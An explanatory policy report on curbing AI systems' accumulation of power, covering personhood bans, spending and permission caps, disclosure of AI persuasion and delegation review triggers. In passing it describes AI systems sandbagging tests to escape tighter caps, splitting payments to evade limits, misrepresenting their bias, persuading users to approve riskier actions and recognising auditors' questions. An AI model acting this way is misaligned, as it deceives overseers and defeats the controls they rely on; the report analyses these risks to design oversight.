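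The owner or user is liable for any harm an AI system causes, and the developer is liable only for defects. Claggett told Route Fifty that he wanted courts to hold the human responsible and not "some machine that somebody hid behind" (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). Keeping liability with people and companies follows from the ban on AI systems owning property. Liebman notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that an AI system that owed damages would probably need a right to own property to pay them.

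A parent company normally doesn't have to pay for harm done by its subsidiary. Both bills list the same exceptions: the parent deliberately left the subsidiary too poor to pay damages, someone used the corporate structure to hide liability, or the parent directed the AI system from behind layers of companies. Missouri's bill would have let courts use these exceptions when an AI system caused significant harm, while under Ohio's, the parent would owe nothing for violations unless the injured person proved one of the exceptions.

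Neither bill sets a fine or appoints an inspector. That may not matter much for title, because a land registry can refuse to record a deed in an AI system's name, and a court can treat any such deed as void.

Neither bill had become law by November 2026. A Missouri committee endorsed a revised HB 1769 in February, according to LegiList's *HB 1769*, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows a 9–0 committee vote for its companion, HB 1746, in March. The legislature adjourned in May without passing either. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three hearings in October and November 2025 and none since. Claggett chairs the committee that has to approve his bill. In November 2026, with a mid-December deadline approaching, News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that he thought none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote.

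### The bans already in force

*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an analysis of the movement, reports that legislators have introduced related bills in twelve states since 2022 and that four states have enacted laws: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood. The laws vary considerably in scope.

A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Liebman traces the law largely to farmers' worries about animal rights. The first draft omitted the word "nonhuman" and made no exception for companies, so it could have threatened the personhood of people and corporations. The sponsor replaced that draft within a week. The final version preserves the status of corporations and other business entities, presumably including any run by an AI system.

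A 2024 Utah law bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, as recorded in ETO AGORA, defines personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so the ban also covers a status like that of a company. But the law does not stop a private firm from letting an AI system run its accounts.

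Liebman found that legislators removed the prohibition from North Dakota's 2023 bill and left only a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) explains that the law excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". Companies aren't natural persons either and still own property, so if the law reaches no further than those terms, it may leave room for a corporate form of AI personhood.

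More bills may follow. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, although KGOU's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that nearly all the state's AI bills had stalled. A Kentucky representative has requested one for 2027, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by a simple majority, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates the strength of such laws when it objects that they close the question permanently.

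### Why title is not control

Suppose a woman owns a $3 million portfolio, and for five years she asks an AI system every morning what to do with it and makes every trade it recommends. The AI system has decided where all the money went, but under the Ohio bill she owns the portfolio, the AI system owns nothing, and nobody has broken any rule.

Despite the word "controlling", the property clause does not forbid anyone to let an AI system run an account. It only denies AI systems recognition as legal entities capable of control. The drafters evidently expected people to let AI systems run accounts, because they also assigned ownership of assets that AI systems have "managed". Likewise, a board of human directors may adopt every recommendation an AI system makes.

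Legal title has some value even when an AI system manages the assets. A woman who owns the portfolio her AI system manages can dismiss the system tomorrow and keep her money without winning a lawsuit against it. A court that wants to freeze the portfolio knows whom to order. A ban on AI ownership therefore keeps the transfer of power legally reversible, although after five years of relying on the system she may no longer know how to manage the money herself.

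Software might not even need a cooperative owner to control property. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued from 2014 onwards that existing company law could give software most of the practical powers of a legal person without making it one. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose members can set most of its rules in an operating agreement. A person forms an LLC and signs an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides. She transfers money and the program to the company, then resigns as its only member. If the company survives her resignation, it can own property, make contracts and sue as the program directs.

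The main objection to an LLC with no members is that it may not survive. Under the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, but a court could decide that legislators never meant to allow companies with no members, or a legislature could make the rule mandatory. Banks also usually want to know which people control a company before opening an account. Removing every member may be unnecessary anyway, because a single human member who signs whatever the program proposes achieves nearly the same result.

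Liebman cites an argument by the legal scholar Linda Halsey that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. Under Ohio's bill, a court might treat such a company's operating agreement as a void appointment of an AI manager. But the bill's property clause would assign the assets to the "person" responsible for operating the program, and the bill counts companies as persons. If the company operates the program that runs it, the responsible person is the company itself. Legislators could fix this by requiring a named human for every asset.

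They could also cap control directly. An AI system could count as controlling an asset if it can start a transaction that takes effect without a person's approval. Bank and access records would show whether it can. US securities law similarly treats anyone with the power to vote or sell shares as a beneficial owner, even if someone else holds the title. The control test would cover an agent with access to a payment account, but not the adviser in the portfolio example. Detecting the adviser's influence would require checking how often people depart from its advice.

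### Limits on a single agent

For AI systems that do act on their own, people can set caps above zero on permissions, budgets and tools. Stix and colleagues recommend granting only what a task requires. Before granting a tool, they say, the deployer should consider every action it makes possible, including harmful ones, and then use permissions to block as many unnecessary actions as possible.

An agent that books a conference trip, for example, needs to read one calendar and pay airlines and hotels. Its owner could give it a virtual payment card that works only for travel, has a total limit of $2,000 and expires after a week. The agent doesn't need the owner's email password or the power to add new payees. The card issuer should enforce the limit, so the agent can't exceed it by malfunctioning or misreading its instructions.

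The $2,000 limit applies to the running total because an AI system could get around a limit on each payment by making many small ones. An owner can also require a person to approve any payment above a set amount, but that doesn't replace a cap on the total. A cap on the total also works for other resources, such as the computing power that AI systems may use for research on AI capabilities.

### Limits on many agents together

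If a company runs 10,000 agents and each can spend up to $500 a day, together they can spend $5 million a day. The company can double that by starting another 10,000. An agent with permission to start other agents could do the same, unless the new ones have to share its budget.

Stix and colleagues say growth of this kind could lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. They think society will probably reach this state unless people manage the pressures to delegate more to AI. Inspectors who checked one agent at a time could miss it, because every agent might be within its own limits.

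To enforce a cap on the total, regulators would need to tell agents apart. Each agent that can move money would need a permanent identity, linked to the credentials it uses to sign payments. A register would record the accounts it can use, its limits, and the person or company that owns it. The Ohio bill's attribution rule would help identify the owner, but the bill creates no register.

The payment system would also have to check the register before each payment goes through. Suppose a company's agents may commit a total of $1 million and have already committed $990,000. Five agents look up the total at the same moment, see that $10,000 is left, and spend $5,000 each. The total is now $1,015,000, even though every agent checked the limit. The system can prevent this by reserving money for one agent before it answers the next.

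Regulators must then decide which agents to add together. Adding them up by owner would catch a company with 10,000 agents, but not two million households that each let an agent manage $5,000. Together, those agents would manage $10 billion without any household coming near a limit. If most of them run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake or pursue the same unwanted goal. The register should therefore also record the underlying model, so that regulators can calculate a total for each model. That total is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about than any single owner's total.

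Such a register would be expensive and intrusive, since it would show officials which households let software manage their savings. It would also miss agents that people run on their own hardware and fund with cryptocurrency. As the total approached the cap, someone would have to ration what was left, perhaps by auction. An aggregate cap is probably most practical inside one organisation or payment network, where someone already keeps the accounts.

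### How tight a cap should be

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, calculate the best cap for a simple case. An AI system chooses a number *a*, such as an amount to spend. The right number, θ, depends on circumstances that only the AI system can see, and all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The person loses (*a* − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The AI system prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The person can forbid any choice above a cap, so the AI system chooses θ + *b* or the cap, whichever is lower.

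For example, an AI system could set budgets for a department's projects, which each need between $0 and $100,000. It prefers to give each project $25,000 more than it needs, a bias of 0.25. With a cap of $75,000, a project that needs $20,000 gets $45,000. A project that needs $60,000 gets $75,000 instead of the $85,000 the AI system would prefer. A project that needs $90,000 also gets $75,000, which is $15,000 too little.

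Raising the cap slightly makes a difference only when the AI system would otherwise hit it. The extra money helps projects that need more than the cap, and is wasted on those that need less. Added up over all projects, the benefit of a small increase is proportional to (1 − cap)² and the harm to *b*². The best cap makes them equal:

best cap = 1 − *b*

A more biased agent warrants a tighter cap because it reaches the cap on more projects that don't need the money. With a bias of 0.25, the best cap is 0.75. The person's average loss, for any cap between *b* and 1, is:

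average loss = cap × *b*² + (1 − cap)³/3 − 2*b*³/3

Without a cap, the average loss is *b*², or 0.0625 in this case. The best cap reduces it by a third, to 0.0417. Bergemann and colleagues use a cap of 0.7 in their illustration, which gives a loss of 0.0423, so a small error in setting the cap makes little difference. A cap of 0.5, however, gives the same loss as no cap. If the person banned the AI system and chose without knowing θ, their best choice would be 0.5. The average loss in this model would then be 0.0833, twice the loss under the best cap.

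| Bias | Best cap | Average loss without a cap | Average loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.5, the cap no longer has any advantage over a ban. The AI system wants at least 0.5 for every project, so it always chooses the cap, and the person gains nothing from its knowledge.

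Uncertainty about the bias is another reason for a tight cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, it still averages 0.25, but the best single cap falls from 0.75 to about 0.65. The cap falls because the formula uses the average of *b*², which gives more weight to large biases.

Testing the AI system before setting its cap helps if more capable systems are less biased. The person can then offer a looser cap for a higher score, since a weak system cannot fake a capability it lacks. If more capable systems are more biased, the person would want to set a tighter cap for a higher score, but a capable system can avoid the tighter cap by deliberately doing badly. Bergemann and colleagues show that, in that case, the person does best by setting the same cap whatever the score.

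They call their setting oversimplified, and some of its assumptions fail for an agent that can persuade people. One is that the person commits to the cap in advance and never reconsiders it. With a bias of 0.25 and a cap of 0.75, the AI system hits the cap on half of all projects, and half of those need more money. If it asks for an exception each time, half of its requests will be justified, and it may have excellent evidence for them. If the person always agrees, the loss returns to 0.0625. Refusing every request gives a smaller loss, even though half of the refusals are mistakes.

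A persuasive agent could also convince people that its bias is smaller than it is, or change what they want. The model covers one decision at a time, so the AI system in it can't use today's spending to influence tomorrow's cap. The model also leaves out catastrophes, since even the largest possible error in it does limited harm. Most of these omissions suggest that the cap for a persuasive agent should be tighter than 1 − *b*.

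### What caps cost and who objects

Even the best cap leaves some projects short of money, a quarter of them in the example with a bias of 0.25. Tight permissions also slow work down, because an agent has to stop whenever it needs access that nobody foresaw.

Competition makes these drawbacks harder to accept. President Trump has argued that state regulation would slow the United States in its race with China, and KGOU reports that Florida, Utah and Oklahoma have held back from regulating since his executive order against it. Companies gain more from ignoring some caps than others. A ban on AI ownership barely affects a company, because it can keep its assets in its own name and use AI as before. A cap on control takes away some of the speed that made the AI system attractive. People are therefore likely to accept a cap more easily the less it restricts AI systems.

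TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, testified against the Ohio bill. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, agree that a machine's ability to talk doesn't make it human, but consider the bill too broad. Claggett himself told News 5 Cleveland that every AI bill he knew of in his committee raised problems of liberty or imposed unnecessary burdens. A legislature could cap what AI systems own without declaring that they aren't conscious, which is the part of the bill that *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects to most strongly, on the grounds that legislators can't settle a scientific question by statute.

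States can also make people liable without mentioning personhood. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains. This rule removes one common reason for a personhood ban, but it does not limit what AI systems control.

A more fundamental objection, made by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, is that giving AI systems some rights would make people safer. An AI system with its own goals has little to lose by resisting people who may switch it off or retrain it at any time. People know this, so they have reason to act against it first. If the AI system could own property and enforce contracts, both sides could gain from repeated trade and would lose those gains by fighting. A total ban on AI ownership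 rules out this arrangement.

The argument depends on AI systems having lasting goals and on people having something to offer in return. If AI systems came to do nearly everything better and more cheaply, the gains from trading with people might shrink. Trade could also transfer wealth to AI systems peacefully and legally, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* allows that personhood might encourage safe behaviour, but also that it might help AI systems accumulate resources.

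A compromise would be to let AI systems own a small amount under supervision, with a cap on the total. This would preserve some of the incentive to cooperate and limit what AI systems could accumulate. It would also give up the main advantage of a ban on ownership, which is that any ownership is visibly a breach. Once an AI system may own $1,000, raising the limit to $2,000 is only a change of degree.

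## Requiring disclosure of AI influence

Caps on accounts and permissions don't limit the influence AI systems gain through advice, advertising and argument, like that of the adviser in the portfolio example. Legislators have mostly responded to this kind of influence by requiring disclosure.

A duty to disclose AI influence can reveal that a message came from an AI system, that an AI system helped an official decide a case, or how much AI influence an organisation exerts in total. Nearly all the law in force in late 2026 concerns messages, and a few rules cover official decisions. Almost none require disclosure of the total, although a tripwire against the slow accumulation of power needs it.

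### What the law makes people reveal

The broadest disclosure duties are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply chatbots must design them so that people know from the start that they are dealing with AI. Suppliers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act, gives suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and AI-written text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

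The exemptions cover much of the influence that could build up slowly. A chatbot needs no notice if it is obviously an AI. The notice also doesn't apply to AI systems that work in the background or reach people through a human intermediary, so a canvasser can read out an AI system's arguments without mentioning it. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, published text needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer has to examine the substance, not just the spelling. But an AI system could still write every editorial in a newspaper without a label, as long as an editor had reviewed each one this way. Media companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can use their existing editorial procedures to claim this exemption, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European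 Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

Since 2019, a California law has forbidden people to use a bot to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers only accounts that run almost entirely without a person. It sets no penalty of its own, but state prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair-competition law.

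The state's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their suppliers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, or pay $5,000 per violation per day. The Act does not cover text, the medium with the most evidence of AI persuasion. Suppliers must also offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. According to National Law Review, an amendment that reached the governor in September 2026 would drop the visible label and replace the detection tool with one that only verifies disclosures.

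Rules about official decisions are rarer. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system helps make a decision about them, but the EU has postponed that duty. The United Kingdom has a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Since February 2024, government policy has required central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Each record describes the tool's purpose, its data and the role people have in the decision. The policy exempts sensitive uses such as national security and sets no fine for departments that fail to publish.

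Compliance has been poor. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had only 33 records that January. In a National Audit Office survey more than a year earlier, 32 of 87 government bodies said they were using AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since some tools fall outside the policy, but 33 records is very few for an entire central government. Even a complete register of this kind would list tools without showing how much each one decides, so a tool that screens ten million claims a year would get one record, the same as a tool that screens ten.

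### Labels inform people but rarely protect them

Most of these laws assume that people who know a message came from AI will treat it more carefully. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message had a label naming an expert AI model as the author, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label.

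The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Participants who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. They moved about one point less than those who saw the human label, a difference also within the range of chance. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the small differences can't be explained by people overlooking or doubting it. Few people had firm views on the topics. Participants answered in July 2024, so reactions may have changed.

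In a newer experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 British adults talk live with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in a group that saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points in a group that saw a prominent label based on the EU's design. Nearly everyone in both groups knew they were talking to an AI system, so they learned nothing new from the label. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing one.

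A third group saw the same label with an explanation that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and hide this aim. They could also read the start of the instructions, including the position the chatbot would argue for. Their support rose by 6.3 points, so revealing the purpose halved the effect but did not eliminate it. They also argued against the chatbot more in their heads and favoured heavier penalties for the campaign behind it.

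A vaguer warning may not work as well. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), some participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The persuasion rate was 55.5%, compared with about 61% without the disclosure, and the difference was not statistically significant.

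Other studies did find that people penalise AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of health misinformation, though strong arguments partly offset this effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust.

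The findings conflict partly because researchers measured different things. People can trust a source less, or rate its text lower, and still change their minds as much as anyone else. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found roughly this pattern. Warnings that a chatbot tended to flatter its users lowered their trust in it but had limited effect on how far they followed its advice. A disclosure label probably has little effect on persuasion when a message is full of evidence, as most AI-written messages in these studies were.

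### AI against expert persuaders

Labels matter more if AI systems are more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of these experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated it again.

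The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about an unrelated topic. AI systems moved people by about 13 to 14 points on the same measure.

| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
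|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI system's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

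The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI system increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on each policy conversation, which few voters would do for a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the number of people an AI system reaches may matter more than how persuasive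 it is, and they don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Reporting the total

A label on each message doesn't show how many people received it. A resident who sees a labelled message about a housing referendum doesn't know whether the sponsor sent it to 50 people or to half the city. A sponsor can also make up for a label's effect by reaching more people, since AI conversations are cheap. If disclosing its purpose cuts the average shift from 12.6 points to 6.3, the sponsor can get the same total shift by reaching twice as many people.

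An aggregate report would show the total. The organisation that runs or pays for the AI system would file the report with an election authority or a similar body, which could publish it and compare the total with a tripwire.

| Item | What the organisation reports |
|---|---|
| Messages | Number of AI-written messages and AI conversations, and the time people spent on them |
| Recipients | Number of different people reached, and how often |
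| Topics | Each subject and the position the AI system argued for |
| Sponsor | Who paid, and who owns or controls the payer |
| AI's share of drafting | Share of messages sent unedited, after light edits, and after a person rewrote them |
| Instructions | The goal and method that the sponsor gave the AI system |

The EU's regulation on political advertising already requires sponsors to identify themselves and explain how they use personal data to target people. It doesn't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider it a better model than the chatbot label. They warn that sponsors can misreport their purpose, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare a sponsor's figures with its supplier's usage records and bills.

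The formula for setting a line below the danger level also works here. Suppose 3,000 people changing sides would reverse a close city referendum. If one conversation in 20 changes a vote, an AI campaign must reach 60,000 people to decide the outcome. Suppose also that the campaign's reach doubles every two weeks, sponsors report every four weeks, and the election authority needs two more weeks to respond. The reach could double three times in the six weeks before the response takes effect, so the review trigger should be 60,000 × 2⁻³ = 7,500 people.

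The duty to report has to start lower, so that officials can see how fast the campaign is growing. Because its reach quadruples between reports, if sponsors have to start reporting once a campaign reaches 1,875 people, the first report will arrive by the time it reaches 7,500. A café that uses AI to write to 300 customers would never have to file.

The weakest assumption in this example is that one conversation in 20 changes a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, but those people answered a survey minutes later, and the effect faded. If only one conversation in 100 changes a vote, the trigger rises to 37,500 people. Outside election campaigns, the authority would need to keep a running total, as with spending limits, because 5,000 new people a month add up to 60,000 in a year.

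To catch campaigns split among several sponsors, the authority should count sponsors with a common owner as one, and AI companies could report totals for each topic across all their customers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies might gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to their models, because the companies decide which positions the models will argue for. The companies' reports should therefore list the positions that their models refuse to defend.

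The same form could cover messages inside an organisation. In a slow transfer of power, the most important audience may be the few people who can widen an AI system's permissions. A company could report how many requests for more access, money or autonomy its AI systems drafted and how many its managers approved. A rising approval rate would be a reason to review the requests, even if each one looked sensible. Audited disclosure of compute use would show how much work AI systems do in AI research.

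These reports would have drawbacks. Sponsors would have to keep records of their audiences, which hackers or hostile officials could misuse, so the reports should contain counts but no names. U.S. courts have protected anonymous political speech, and a sponsor might challenge the requirement on that ground. Disclosure could also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment judged the campaign's methods more harshly once they knew its purpose, and a health agency that used AI to explain vaccination might get the same reaction.

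### The precedent of foreign agents

The United States has combined labels with regular reports since 1938, when Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) after an investigation into Nazi propaganda. The Act allows people to speak for a foreign government but requires them to register with the Justice Department, label the material they distribute and file copies of it. Every six months, they must also report their activities, income and spending.

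The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people to register within ten days of agreeing to act at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, if their work includes political activities, public relations, fundraising or lobbying officials. A foreign principal can be a government, a party, a company or an individual abroad. The duty to register depends on this relationship and has no minimum amount of activity, so a single paid article can be enough. But a "request" can be hard to distinguish from a shared opinion, and investigators often need private correspondence to prove one. A threshold based on the number of messages or recipients is easier to verify.

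FARA exempts diplomats, lawyers representing clients in court, and people engaged in ordinary private trade or in religious, academic or scientific work. In 1995, Congress also exempted most agents of foreign companies who register under the less demanding domestic lobbying law. Active registrants fell from about 900 in the late 1980s to fewer than 400 in the mid-2010s, a drop that officials attributed partly to this exemption. A similar exemption for commercial AI services would probably remove most AI influence from the reports, because nearly all of it comes from services that companies sell.

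Compliance was weak for decades. In 2016, the Justice Department's Inspector General found that more than half of the initial registrations in a sample were late. The department had brought only seven criminal cases under the Act between 1966 and 2015. Registrations rose after 2017, when prosecutors charged Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, over unregistered work for Ukraine. The increase suggests that many people had known about the duty to register but had not expected anyone to enforce it. In February 2025, the attorney general limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

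FARA did leave a public record that journalists and researchers still use to trace foreign lobbying. Reports of AI influence could avoid some of FARA's weaknesses, because AI systems produce logs from which an authority could collect the counts automatically. The authority would still need staff to look for sponsors who file nothing, since a count of zero might mean either that there was no influence or that nobody reported it.

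### Influence that disclosure misses

Private advice is the largest gap. Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, some of them about politics. They already know they are talking to an AI system, so a label adds nothing, and there is usually no paying sponsor to disclose. If one popular assistant leaned slightly towards a position, it could sway more people than any campaign. Its supplier could let auditors ask it standard questions and publish the results with the number of conversations on each topic. That would reveal a consistent lean across users but could miss a system that adapted its advice to each person or recognised the auditors' questions.

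People also repeat AI arguments as their own. A councillor may ask a chatbot about a planning dispute and then repeat its argument in a meeting. The EU's label for published text wouldn't apply to her speech, and a duty to disclose every such conversation would be intrusive and impossible to enforce. Researchers could survey councillors about their use of AI, or check whether speeches have become more alike. Either method would give a rough estimate of AI influence across a whole council, which might be enough to start a review but not to accuse anyone.

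Labels may also become so common that people stop noticing them. California has required warnings about carcinogens since 1986, and they now appear on so many products and buildings that they seldom help anyone choose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even their stronger disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes evidence that people distrust AI-written text mainly when they believe some of the content is AI-written and some is not. If nearly every message carried a label, that distrust might also fade. Reports to an authority don't depend on public attention in the same way, because an official compares the total with the tripwire even if nobody else reads it.

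## Triggering review when more decisions are delegated to AI

Organisations usually give AI systems authority in stages. A system may start by drafting advice, then carry out decisions that an official has approved, and eventually act by itself and report afterwards. People can set a review trigger at any point in this process, based on how independently one system acts or on how many decisions all of an organisation's systems make together. Most existing triggers apply to one system or one decision, so they can miss a large transfer of power made up of small ones.

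### Five levels of delegation

Engineers have ranked machines by their independence for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts a newer scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user. The table applies that scale to the city that lets AI agents place purchase orders.

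| Level | User's role | What the purchasing agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Looks up prices or fills in forms when a clerk asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with a clerk, who can edit or take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the purchase, and asks the clerk for preferences and advice |
| 4 | Approver | Completes the purchase, and stops only for obstacles it can't resolve and actions that need approval |
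| 5 | Observer | Buys without asking, while the clerk can only read the log or shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. They describe one agent, with the same model and tools, doing the same research task at each of the five levels. A regulator could therefore limit an agent's level without first deciding which capabilities are dangerous.

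They also propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent to an independent body, along with evidence that it never acts above a stated level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given setting. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate, so each expansion of the agent's reach would trigger another review.

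An agent's certified level is accurate only if the user reviews what the agent asks them to approve. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money for itself is about as risky as one that needs no approval. If a clerk approves everything, a level 4 agent becomes a level 5 agent with no change to its software. A misaligned agent could also gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

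A law that refers to levels has to specify the scale. At level 2 of the scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the AI system is a consultant to a person, whereas at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the person is a consultant to the AI system. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reserves its highest level for agents that can delegate authority to other agents. This matters for the gradual accumulation of power because such an agent can multiply the number of decisions AI systems make while its own level stays the same.

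### Triggers already in use

Canada's federal government bases its trigger on a system's likely effects. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into production. They must publish the results and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system's design, its data and the decisions it will affect. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses the percentage score to place the project at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards.

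| Impact level | Score | Experts who review the system | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (little) | 0–25% | None | The system may make it | None |
| 2 (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | The system may make it | None |
| 3 (high) | 51–75% | At least one | A person | Head of the department |
| 4 (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

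According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only help an officer decide, so a department can't avoid the assessment by leaving the final decision to a person.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior approval for autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. An approved weapon needs a new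 review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved.

The exemptions are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt. Breaking Defense reported after the 2023 revision that the deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". It quoted a Pentagon statement suggesting that no weapon had yet had to go through the review, though later statements were more ambiguous. Nobody may have proposed a weapon that met the conditions, or officials may have waived the review for those that did. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the review requirement deters risky projects or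 fails to catch them.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to express concern about a rapid update and ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force.

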